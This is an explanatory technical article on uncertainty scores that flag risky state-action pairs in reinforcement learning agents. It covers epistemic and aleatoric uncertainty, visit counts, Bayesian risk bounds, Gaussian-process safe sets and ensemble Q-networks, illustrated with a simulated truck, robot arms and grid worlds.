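# Uncertainty measures for flagging risky state-action regions in reinforcement learning agents

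## What an uncertainty flag is and what it can signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, uses rewards to learn which actions to take. After training, the agent outputs an action in every situation, even if its training contained nothing similar. An uncertainty flag is a warning on such an output. It relies on a number that measures how little experience the agent has with that situation and action. If the number crosses a limit, the agent picks a different action or a more cautious controller takes over. Engineers have tried these flags on simulated trucks, robot arms and video-streaming software.

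According to *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025), researchers at first studied uncertainty mostly as a guide to exploration, where an agent earns a bonus for trying the states and actions it is least sure about. Using uncertainty to steer agents towards safe actions is more recent and has nearly the opposite aim.

### A truck that may change lanes

The example in this section is a truck-driving agent trained in a traffic simulator, from *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020). The truck is 16 metres long, including its trailer, and shares a one-way, three-lane highway with 25 cars. A slow car is ahead, and once a second the agent must decide whether to stay behind it or pull out.

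The state $s$ consists of the positions and speeds of the truck and of every vehicle within 200 metres. There are ten possible actions $a$. Nine combine one of three accelerations with staying in lane, moving left or moving right, and the tenth is a hard brake. A policy is a rule that maps states to actions. After each action, the simulator returns a new state and a reward $r$, which increases with the truck's speed. Starting a lane change subtracts 1 point from the reward, and a collision subtracts 10 and ends the run.

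The return is the sum of rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 for the truck. The Q-value of a state-action pair, $Q^\pi(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$.

A Q-value estimates future reward, and danger affects it only as one penalty among others. Suppose, using invented figures and a discount factor of 0.99 per second, that staying behind the slow car earns 0.6 points a second indefinitely, for a return of 0.6 / (1 − 0.99) = 60. Overtaking earns 1 point a second, less 1 for the lane change, so the return is 99 if all goes well and −11 if the truck collides at once. With a collision probability $p$, the Q-value of overtaking is $99(1-p) - 11p = 99 - 110p$, which stays above 60 until $p$ reaches about 0.35. An agent that always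 takes the action with the highest Q-value would therefore overtake even with a one-in-three chance of a crash. A harsher collision penalty would lower that threshold, but *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) notes that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training.

Agents also differ in where their experience comes from. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of recordings, such as logs of past drives. An online agent gathers experience as it acts, and outside a simulator its mistakes can do real damage. One system can use both methods. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) trained a robot arm online to plug in a USB connector, in three-hour sessions on the hardware. It trained the arm's recovery controller offline, on 200 recordings of human operators steering the arm away from near-failures, because practising recovery online would have meant experimenting close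 to failure. Filling a gap in an offline dataset requires new experience, which an online agent can gather at some risk.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

More experience would reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the environment.

The truck faces both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a car is following some distance behind in the left lane. Its driver may hold a steady speed or accelerate into the gap, and the state contains positions and speeds but no intentions. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because after a million similar encounters the agent could have an excellent estimate of how often drivers accelerate and still be unable to tell what this one will do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) gives the similar case of a pedestrian who may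 turn left or right. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lists other sources of chance: random rewards, random transitions between states and the randomness of the agent's own policy.

Now suppose the car behind is travelling at 55 metres per second. In training, cars had desired speeds between 15 and 35. If the truck pulls out, the outcome may not be random, since the car cannot brake in time. The agent's uncertainty is epistemic because it has no data on this situation.

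The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the state records. If the state included the other car's turn signal, more data could remove some of the uncertainty about what its driver will do.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the distinction a formula. Let $y_i$ be the model's prediction of the $i$-th quantile of the return for a pair $(s,a)$, where low quantiles stand for bad luck and high ones for good luck. Let $\theta$ range over the models that remain plausible given the data. The total variance then splits exactly in two:

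$$\mathrm{Var}_{\theta,i}[y_i] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_\theta(y_i)\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\mathbb{E}_\theta(y_i)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

Suppose two models each predict one bad-luck and one good-luck return for an action. If the first model predicts 2 and 10 and the second predicts 4 and 8, luck matters a lot in both models and their predictions are roughly similar. The epistemic part is 1, the aleatoric part is 9 and the total is 10. If the first predicts 1 and 3 and the second predicts 9 and 11, luck hardly matters in either model, but their estimates of the action's value differ. The epistemic part is then 16 and the aleatoric part is 1. The average prediction is 6 in both cases, so the Q-value alone would not distinguish them.

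The variance is entirely epistemic with no data and becomes entirely aleatoric as the data grows towards infinity. Between those limits, the split is harder to estimate than the formula suggests. Agents usually learn by bootstrapping, updating the Q-value of one state-action pair towards a target built from their own estimate for the next pair. Clements and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic term then measures uncertainty about this one-step target, not the whole return. The targets also move as the policy changes, and *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* cites both problems as reasons why good uncertainty estimates are hard to get in reinforcement learning.

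### Score, threshold and response

Every flagging system has three parts. A score $u(s,a)$ assigns a number to the pair, with higher meaning less sure. A threshold $\tau$ turns the number into a yes or no. A response fixes what happens after a yes. In the simplest arrangement:

$$\text{executed action} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } u(s,a) < \tau \\ \text{fallback action} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

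For the truck, the fallback could be to stay in lane and brake hard.

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build such a system for video streaming, where an agent picks the resolution of the next video segment and a simple, well-tried rule is the fallback. If the threshold is too low, the system abandons the learned policy in conditions where that policy performs best, and if it is too high, the system keeps using the policy after conditions no longer justify it. They treat the threshold as a choice about how much performance the operator will give up for safety, to be settled by experiment for each system.

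The parts of a flag are separable, and the same score can drive opposite responses. Lütjens and colleagues score each candidate movement of a vehicle near pedestrians by the variance of its predicted collision probability. They add this variance to the movement's cost, without a hard threshold, using a weight that rises during training from −50,000 to +200. High uncertainty therefore lowers a movement's cost early in training and raises it by the end.

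### Three things called "risky"

In ordinary speech, all three of the following driving actions are risky. Steering left into a car alongside will cause a crash, and an agent trained in a simulator may have experienced many such crashes. Pulling out ahead of a driver who might accelerate has an outcome that depends on chance. The agent has rarely, if ever, encountered pulling out ahead of the car travelling at 55 metres a second.

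Researchers use the word "risk" to mean different things. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, it means aleatoric uncertainty about the outcome of an action. Shithil and Liu use it for the predicted chance of a future safety violation, which is the output of a safety critic. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) define a risk function that equals 1 for states unknown to the agent and 0 for all others.

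An action's uncertainty may not reflect its danger. A crash that is certain to happen has no variance, so its aleatoric uncertainty is zero. If the agent has also seen it thousands of times, its epistemic uncertainty is close to zero too. The most dangerous action available may therefore have the lowest score for both kinds of uncertainty. An action whose return varies between good and excellent, however, has high aleatoric uncertainty but is not dangerous.

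### Danger and uncertainty in four combinations

An action can be dangerous or safe depending on the road, and the agent may or may not have enough training data to tell which. Together, these distinctions give four cases, shown here for a flag that uses only epistemic uncertainty.

| | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Low danger** | Following a car at a normal speed and distance. No flag, correctly. | Staying in lane while a car at 55 m/s, already ahead, pulls away. Flag: a false alarm. |
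| **High danger** | Steering into a car alongside, a crash familiar from training. No flag: a miss. | Pulling out in front of a car approaching at 55 m/s. Flag, correctly. |

Missing a familiar hazard is the more worrying of the two errors. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, a truck approaches an intersection where obstacles hide the crossing traffic. An agent trained to maximise average return drove through at full speed whenever it saw no car, and it collided in 10.8% of test runs like those it was trained on. In one example of such a collision, its estimated distribution of returns included the small chance of a crash. The training data included the hazard, but driving at full speed still gave a better average return. A second agent, trained to maximise the average of the worse half of outcomes, collided in 0.1% of runs and took 24.0 seconds to cross instead of 15.8. Hoel and colleagues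 did not compute an epistemic score in that test, so we can only infer that it would have stayed low. That inference is fairly safe for common hazards but less so for rare ones. Elsewhere in the same study, an epistemic threshold prevented some collisions in familiar traffic, perhaps because the agent had seldom met those situations.

Clements and colleagues built a small grid world with the same problem. A path along a cliff edge earns 4.8 points on average, but wind has a 5% probability of knocking the agent off. A path further back always earns 4 points. More data would only confirm that the edge path has the higher average score.

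Harmless novelty can cause very frequent false alarms. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) sorted robot runs by whether they succeeded and whether the conditions were familiar or new. Their robots learned by copying demonstrations, not from rewards, but the same problem applies to flags in reinforcement learning. One detector they tested measures only how far the robot's current observation is from observations in earlier successful runs. Averaged over five tasks, only 24% of successful runs passed without an alarm. The robots could often cope with new conditions, but a novelty score doesn't measure whether they can.

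Uncertainty alone would catch every hazard in one setting, where no familiar state is dangerous. García and Fernández start from a safe but mediocre controller and count only the states it visits as known. They assume that none of these is an error state, meaning one where the run ends in damage. They grant that many unknown states are harmless, so flagging every unknown state would raise false alarms but miss no hazards. The assumption is reasonable when all the data come from a controller that never fails, but it does not hold for an agent like the truck, which learned partly by crashing.

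Even when the data contains no crashes, treating every failure as unfamiliar does not work very well in complicated tasks. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested safety filters on a simulated robot arm pulling the middle block from a stack of three. Without a filter, 41% of runs failed. The failure rate fell to 28% with a filter trained only on successes, for which all failures are novel, and to 30% with one that guarded only against failures it had learned to recognise. A filter that guarded against both kinds of failure lowered the rate to 20%, but 8% of its runs timed out, compared with 1% for the simpler filters. The success-only filter also had less training data, which may partly explain why it failed more often than the combined filter.

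Physical tests support the same conclusion. Across two simulated tasks and the USB task, Shithil and Liu compared a flag for predicted danger, a flag for epistemic uncertainty, and a combined flag triggered by either. The combined flag resulted in 23.5% fewer unsafe events than the danger flag and 31.1% fewer than the uncertainty flag.

### Why the score needs the action, and where actions lead

The truck can choose among ten actions in the same state, and the agent's experience can cover some of them far better than others. With the speeding car approaching from behind, Hoel and colleagues measured an uncertainty above 0.025 for changing lanes and about 0.015 for staying in lane and braking gently. At their threshold of 0.02, a score for each state-action pair blocks the lane change and allows the braking, while a single score for the state would block or allow both. Another reason to check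 an action before it starts is that a lane change in this simulator takes four seconds and the truck cannot abort it.

In a simple driving task, Seo and colleagues found that a filter reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on safe and unsafe cases) of 0.77 when its score used only the state, and 0.92 when it used state and action together. Their filter works on predictions from a world model, a learned model of what the environment does next, and such a model tends to predict a familiar-looking result for an unfamiliar action. In one of their examples, the car drives into a region missing from the data, and the model predicts that it will next be back somewhere safe, so the predicted state looks ordinary and only the step leading to it is strange.

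Some systems pool the scores across actions, as in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which aggregates epistemic uncertainty into one number per state. A single number suits decisions about the whole state, such as whether to call for help, but a plain average can hide one action with a high score. If nine actions score 0.01 and the tenth scores 0.05, the average is 0.014, which is below a threshold of 0.02 even though the tenth action exceeds it.

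In reinforcement learning, an action also determines which state comes next, unlike in photo labelling, where one answer has no effect on the next picture. A truck that always keeps right collects almost no experience of the left lane. If it pulls out once, it enters a region where its Q-values rest on little data, and a poor choice there can take it even further from the states it trained on. One reason an agent's experience in use drifts from its training, according to Rotman and colleagues, is that the learned policy can itself lead to states that training never explored. Other road users also respond to the agent, so recordings of their behaviour around a different driver may mislead. Lütjens and colleagues therefore collect fresh data with each new version of the policy.

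The flag also affects which states the agent reaches and what data it collects. When the flag replaces a lane change with hard braking, the truck ends up in a state that its own policy would not have produced, perhaps nearly stationary on a highway, and that state may also be unfamiliar. In online learning, the agent never collects data on a state-action pair that the flag always blocks, so the pair's epistemic score is unlikely to fall even if the action is harmless.

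## Counting experience: known and unknown state-action pairs

The simplest uncertainty score is a count of how often the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$. The pair is "known" once this count reaches some number $m$ and "unknown" before that, so a safety system can flag every unknown pair. This distinction comes from algorithms that steer the agent towards unknown pairs so that it learns quickly.

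### How many visits make a pair known

An agent can estimate the probability of an outcome from how often it has occurred. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture Note 9* uses a Chernoff bound to limit the error. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the frequency observed over $n$ visits, then

$$P(|\hat p - p| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-n\epsilon^2/2}$$

For 95% confidence that the error is at most 0.1, this bound requires 738 visits. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number.

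*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) bases the algorithm E³ ("explicit explore or exploit") on such counts. In an unknown state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there. In a known state, it uses its learned model to plan either a policy that earns close to the best possible reward or a route to an unknown state. Exploration cannot go on forever. If each of 100 states needs 738 visits to become known, the agent can make at most 73,700 visits to unknown states before the next one makes some state known.

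Kearns and Singh proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's average reward comes within $\epsilon$ of that of the best policy whose average reward gets close to its long-run value within $T$ steps. The number of actions needed is polynomial in the number of states, $T$, the maximum reward, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, simplified the method. Their agent keeps a label for each state-action pair and plans as if every unknown pair led to an imaginary state that pays the maximum reward $R_{\max}$ forever. The agent therefore either earns a near-optimal reward or soon learns something new. With $N$ states and $k$ actions, a pair becomes known after this many visits:

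$$K_1 = \max\left(\left\lceil\left(\frac{4NTR_{\max}}{\epsilon}\right)^3\right\rceil,\ \left\lceil -6\ln^3\frac{\delta}{6Nk^2}\right\rceil\right) + 1$$

For ten states, $T = 10$, a maximum reward of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the first term is 4,000 cubed, or 64 billion visits per pair. The formula shows that a finite number of visits is enough, but in practice a designer would pick a much smaller $m$ by experiment.

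A safety flag needs to treat unknown pairs in the opposite way, as the offline method MOReL does by giving them a large penalty. The guarantees for E³ and R-max also don't account for damage done during exploration. Kearns and Singh point out that a long-run average lets an agent recover from its "youthful mistakes", and Brafman and Tennenholtz consider their results interesting mainly where every state can be reached from every other, a condition that fails when a wrecked truck cannot return to the highway.

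*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, extended the idea beyond counts. A "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learner must either give a prediction accurate to within $\epsilon$ or answer "I don't know", which it may do only a limited number of times. Counting visits is one way to meet this standard. If the unknown quantity is an exact linear function of $d$ inputs, the learner can instead predict every other case after $d$ linearly independent examples, so a state-action pair can be known without ever being visited.

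### What a clean record proves

A visit count misses familiar hazards, so a count that measures danger has to include failures as well as visits.

Suppose the agent has tried an action $n$ times, independently and under the same conditions, without a failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

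$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. After 30 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%. Getting the bound under 1% takes 299 clean trials, and getting it under 0.1% takes 2,995. If one trial fails, getting the bound under 1% takes 473 trials instead of 299.

These figures apply to one state-action pair, and the truck has ten actions in every state. The trials also expose the agent to the danger they are supposed to measure. If an action's true failure rate is 1%, the chance of at least one failure in 299 trials is 95%.

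### From counts to a bound on risk

A Bayesian model replaces the known/unknown label with a probability distribution over possible failure rates. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the distribution after $f$ failures and $g$ successes is Beta$(1+f,\,1+g)$. Its mean is the expected failure rate. Its variance measures epistemic uncertainty and shrinks as trials accumulate.

For more than two outcomes, the Dirichlet distribution does the same job. It keeps a number $\alpha_j$ for each possible next state $j$ and adds 1 to that number whenever the agent lands there. With $\alpha_0$ as the sum of all these numbers, the estimated probability of reaching state $j$ has

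$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha_j}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha_j(\alpha_0-\alpha_j)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, used this model to estimate the chance of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps. They combine the mean $\bar\rho$ and variance $V$ of that estimate through the Cantelli inequality, a general bound on how far a random quantity can exceed its mean. With confidence $C$, the risk is at most

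$$\Phi = \bar\rho + \sqrt{\frac{V\,C}{1-C}}$$

The agent may take an action only if $\Phi$ is below a set limit.

If one action has no failures in 18 trials and another has 9 failures in 198, both have an expected failure rate of 5%, but the standard deviations are 4.8% and 1.5%. At 95% confidence, $\Phi$ is 25.7% for the first action and 11.7% for the second. A limit of 15% would therefore block the action that has never failed and allow the one that has failed nine times. Part of the difference in $\Phi$ arises because the inequality holds for any distribution with the same mean and variance, which makes it loose. The exact 95% bound for the first action is 14.6%, just inside the limit. Mitta and colleagues need a general inequality because a risk that builds up over several steps has no simple distribution.

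They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with a narrow bridge, where the agent slips in a random direction 4% of the time. Ordinary Q-learning, without this check, entered unsafe states in about 990 of 1,500 episodes. The cautious agent's results depended heavily on the prior, the values of $\alpha$ before any data. With a risk limit of 1% and a vague prior that still favoured the intended direction, it averaged 0.5 unsafe entries and 385 crossings in 500 episodes. A prior that matched the true slip rate led to more unsafe entries, 14.4 on average. With that prior, the agent correctly estimated a 1% chance of slipping into a neighbouring hazard, so it walked beside hazards that it avoided under the vaguer prior, where its estimate was 6.25%. Tightening the limit to 0.33% reduced the average from 14.4 to 1.1.

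With no prior information and a 1% risk limit, the agent crossed fewer than 30 times in 500 episodes. Near a hazard, every action exceeded the limit, so the agent chose the one with the lowest expected risk. At first this choice was random. If the action did no harm, its estimated risk fell below that of the others, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one run, the agent kept choosing to stay in place until it slipped off the square.

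### Estimating safety at untried points

Visit counts are of little use when states are continuous. The truck will never meet the same positions and speeds twice, so almost every count is 0 or 1. Langford and co-authors adapted E³ to such problems by assuming that nearby states behave alike. Their bound depends on how many small neighbourhoods are needed to cover the state space rather than on the number of states.

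A Gaussian process also relies on similarity, but it gives a graded answer. It starts from a kernel $k(z,z')$, a function that measures how closely the outcomes at two state-action pairs $z$ and $z'$ should agree. Given measured safety costs $y$ at $n$ tried pairs, it returns a mean and a variance for any other pair. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formulas:

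$$\mu(z) = \mathbf{k}^\top(K+\omega^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = k(z,z) - \mathbf{k}^\top(K+\omega^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $\mathbf{k}$ lists the similarities between $z$ and the tried pairs, $K$ holds the similarities among the tried pairs, and $\omega^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

Suppose the agent has tried one state-action pair and measured a cost of 0.2, with noise variance 0.01. The highest acceptable cost is 0.5. The kernel is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance between two pairs in units of the kernel's length scale. The length scale is roughly the distance over which costs stay similar.

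| Distance from the tried pair | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Mean + 2 standard deviations | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.198 | 0.100 | 0.40 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.197 | 0.141 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.478 | 1.13 | No |
| 2 | 0.027 | 0.991 | 2.01 | No |

The mean cost is lowest at the most distant pair only because the model defaults to zero where it has no data. An agent that relied on the mean alone would choose that pair, even though it has the least information about it.

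### Safe sets that grow

The pairs whose pessimistic cost stays within the limit form a safe set:

$$S_n = \{z : \mu_n(z) + \beta_n\sigma_n(z) \le b\}$$

The multiplier $\beta_n$ sets how cautious the agent is, and $b$ is the limit. The agent tries a pair near the edge of the set and updates the model. The standard deviation falls around the new measurement, and more pairs may then qualify for the set.

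SafeOpt (Sui and colleagues, 2015) uses this loop to choose settings that it can test safely. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) notes that methods of this kind have worked on real machines, but only with simple controllers that have few parameters. SafeMDP (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) applied the loop to agents that move between a finite number of states. It also requires a safe way back from each state the agent visits, because the agent could otherwise reach a safe state that it can leave only through unsafe ones.

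MASE, a method by Wachi and colleagues, applies the pessimistic bound to each action. If no action passes, the agent makes an emergency stop and returns to the start, and MASE penalizes the step that led to the stop. The penalty is inversely proportional to the model's uncertainty, so it is larger when the evidence of danger is firm. In two tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot problems with hazards, MASE stayed within its safety limit in every training episode. Its final reward was lower than that of less cautious methods, which Wachi and colleagues attribute to emergency stops cutting exploration short.

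Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the emergency action can in effect stop time in any state. The truck has no such action, because even its hardest braking takes several seconds.

ActSafe judges whole policies and has no emergency stop. It learns a model of how the environment responds and keeps every version of the model that fits the data. A policy is safe if its expected total cost stays within a budget even under the worst of these versions. Among safe policies, the agent first picks those that visit the most uncertain pairs, because data from those pairs enlarge the set of safe policies fastest. It later switches to maximising reward.

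As and colleagues tested ActSafe with Gaussian processes on a simulated pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, with ten exploration episodes each. ActSafe incurred no safety costs. A version that planned with only the mean prediction incurred some, but later earned a higher reward. On three Safety Gym tasks with camera images, ActSafe broke its cost limit far less than the comparison methods and earned slightly less reward than the best of them. These runs began with 200,000 steps of data collection in which violations did not count. As and colleagues consider safety impractical for a neural network that starts from random weights without prior knowledge.

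SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, replaces that unprotected period with a cautious policy from a simulator or from recorded data. This prior policy serves as the fallback. At step $t$, the agent takes its own action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

where $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far, $d$ is the budget and $Q_c$ is the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the prior policy. $Q_c$ includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty at each step. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 5, the agent has used 2, the predicted further cost is 1.5 and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The total is 5.5, so the prior policy takes over. If more data reduce the penalty to 0.5, the total is 4 and the agent may proceed. The sum does not reveal whether danger or ignorance caused a switch.

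Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with a prior policy from a simulator with somewhat different physics. SOOPER stayed within its cost limit throughout learning on all five tasks, and its reward matched or exceeded that of every other method that stayed within the limit. It also stayed within the limit when it learned from images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps. The team then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, sending commands 60 times a second. Over five repetitions, the car's average reward rose to about twice that of the prior policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit. The guarantee covers expected cost over an episode, so individual collisions are still possible.

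### What the guarantees assume

All these methods need some form of smoothness, because without it data from one pair would reveal nothing about another. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proved this for agents that may never leave a feasible zone, a set of state-action pairs from which they can stay safe indefinitely. To enlarge the zone, the agent must rule out bad outcomes for pairs outside it, using only data from inside. Yang and colleagues do this with a Lipschitz constant $L$, which guarantees that two pairs a distance $r$ apart have next states at most $Lr$ apart.

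The estimate of $L$ matters a great deal. In a simple simulated task with position and speed as the state, the true value was 1.73. With an estimate of 1.73 or 1.90, the agent eventually explored all of the largest possible feasible zone, but with 2.00 it explored only 1.08%. The drop is probably so sudden because the states lie on a grid of whole numbers, where a small increase in $L$ can admit several extra outcomes at once. On a pendulum, raising the estimate from 3 to 4 cut the explored share from 52% to 8.6%. An estimate below the true value is worse, because the agent may rule out outcomes that can happen and enter a dangerous region that was not flagged.

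The agent also needs a safe place to start. In the position-and-speed task, Yang and colleagues gave the agent an exact model of a small area around the resting point. Without this area, the agent explored 0.04% of the largest possible zone, and with a slightly larger area, it explored the whole zone. ActSafe assumes at least one policy that is safe from the outset, and SOOPER assumes a prior policy that is cautious in every state. If that prior policy is unsafe in some state, correctly flagging the state still hands control to an unsafe policy.

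Finally, the model must be calibrated: with high probability, the true outcome lies within the stated bounds at every pair. In the table above, the pair at distance 0.1 passed with a bound of 0.48. If the true length scale were a tenth of the assumed one, the correct bound would be 1.71, and the agent would have approved the pair using a bound that was too small. Yang and colleagues show that imperfect bounds can still be safe if the worst outcome they include is at least as bad as the real one.

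Gaussian processes meet the calibration condition in theory if the designer chooses a suitable kernel and knows a limit on the complexity of the true function, but they are hard to scale to large problems. ActSafe uses the disagreement among several neural networks as its uncertainty measure for image-based tasks, and SOOPER does the same in its experiments. No theorem guarantees that this disagreement is calibrated, so the evidence for safety in those experiments comes from the measured costs.

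## Disagreement among value estimates

An agent can train several networks to estimate Q-values directly, whereas ActSafe and SOOPER use networks that predict what the environment will do. If the networks give similar Q-values for a state-action pair, the pair probably resembles the training data. If their Q-values differ widely, the training data did not determine the pair's value, and the agent can use the spread as a score for flagging the pair.

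### Training several Q-networks

A Q-network is a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a Q-value for each action. Its training target for a pair $(s,a)$ is the reward that followed plus the discounted Q-value of the best action in the next state $s'$. For the truck, Hoel and colleagues used an ensemble method from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018):

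1. Create $K$ networks with different random starting weights, and give each its own memory of past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$.
2. At the start of each episode, pick one network at random and take the actions it rates highest until the episode ends.
3. Add each new transition to each memory with a probability of 0.5.
4. Update each network on a random batch from its own memory, using a target computed from its own Q-values.

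Any two networks share about half of their data. Their estimates converge where data are plentiful, because the data they don't share hardly matter there, but can differ where data are scarce, because each network has learned from a different small set of transitions.

This resampling does nothing for pairs that no network has seen. Osband and colleagues give the example of an environment that has so far paid no reward. Every network may learn to output zero everywhere, so the ensemble agrees perfectly about states it has never visited. Their remedy is to add a fixed random function, called a prior, to each network:

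$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_k^-(s',a') - Q_k(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

Training changes $f_k$ to reduce the loss $L_k$ but never changes $p_k$. The factor $\beta$ scales the prior, and $Q_k^-$ is an older copy of the same estimate, which keeps the target steady.

Suppose the true value of a familiar state-action pair is 10, and the scaled priors of three networks there are 3, −2 and 5. The trainable parts learn to output 7, 12 and 5, so each network's sum is 10. At an unseen pair, the priors might be −4, 6 and 1. If the trainable parts still output roughly 7, 12 and 5, the sums are about 3, 18 and 6. The networks disagree because they were not trained to cancel their priors at that pair.

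For linear models with Gaussian noise, Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure produces exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of answers that remain plausible given the data. They did not prove this for deep networks. They also examined dropout, which requires less computation and measures how much one network's output varies when random parts of it are switched off. They showed that this variation is the same whether the network trains on one copy of a dataset or a thousand, which is a basic flaw in a measure of ignorance.

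### From spread to score

Hoel and colleagues use the coefficient of variation as the score, which is the standard deviation of the $K$ Q-values divided by their mean:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\mathrm{sd}_k[Q_k(s,a)]}{\mathrm{mean}_k[Q_k(s,a)]}$$

The agent takes the action with the highest mean Q-value among those with $c_v$ below the threshold. If no action qualifies, it uses the fallback. Here is an invented example with five networks and two actions:

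| Action | Five Q-values | Mean | Standard deviation | $c_v$ | $c_v$ after subtracting 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.0, 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.63 |
| B | 12, 9, 11, 14, 8 | 10.8 | 2.14 | 0.20 | 2.37 |

B has the higher mean, but at a threshold of 0.02 the agent refuses it and takes A.

The last column shows a weakness of this score. In a task that never ends, with a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.099 from every reward lowers every Q-value by 0.099 / (1 − 0.99) = 9.9. The best policy stays the same and the networks disagree as much as before, but A's coefficient rises a hundredfold and the agent must now refuse both actions. Adding 1 point to every reward instead raises every Q-value by 100, which lowers B's coefficient to 0.019, so B passes.

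A negative mean Q-value causes a worse problem. It makes the ratio negative, and so below any positive threshold, which means the measure would not flag states where the agent expects a bad outcome. Taking the absolute value of the mean prevents this, but the ratio still becomes very large when the mean is close to zero.

The plain standard deviation is unaffected by such offsets but grows in proportion to the rewards. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of ensemble spread depends on the task, so a threshold on the raw number does not carry over to other tasks.

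The number of networks also affects how reliable the score is. If the Q-values follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation computed from five networks is typically off by about 35%, and one from ten networks by about 24%. A score may therefore fall just above the threshold only because of the random weights the networks started with.

### Tests on a highway and at an intersection

The truck's ensemble had ten networks. After about four million training steps, the coefficient for the chosen action settled near 0.01 in traffic similar to the training traffic, so Hoel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.02. They then tested the truck in situations outside its training. When they added oncoming vehicles to the road, which had been one-way throughout training, the coefficient was consistently above 0.2.

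In another test, a car stood still 300 metres ahead while slower traffic blocked the next lane. An ordinary single-network agent braked too late and hit the car. The ensemble also gave the highest mean Q-value to keeping its speed, so without the flag it would have crashed as well. But the coefficient crossed the threshold as soon as the car came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked hard. From 25 metres per second, the truck needs about 78 metres to stop with its hardest braking and 312 with gentle braking, so a flag that triggered only gentle braking would not have prevented the crash.

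In the test with the car approaching at 55 metres per second, the single-network agent pulled out and caused a collision. The ensemble agent waited. Once the car had passed, the coefficient for changing lanes dropped below the threshold and the agent overtook.

These results showed early on that the method can work, but the evidence is limited. Hoel and colleagues tested it outside the training conditions in only a few hand-built scenes. In the speeding case, the margin between the permitted braking and the refused lane change was narrow. They also left the flag off during the routine test episodes, so they report no false-alarm rate. Training took 72 hours instead of 36, although they cite an implementation by Osband's group that cuts the extra time to 20%.

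In a larger follow-up test of the flag, *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) trained a car to cross roads with up to four other vehicles, again using ten networks. The coefficient averaged 0.04 in familiar traffic and its 99th percentile was 0.15, so they chose a threshold of 0.2, ten times the truck's threshold. A score of 0.15 was acceptable at the intersection but would have triggered the fallback on the highway. Part of the difference may come from the rewards, since the truck's return can approach 100 while the car's lies between −2 and 1.

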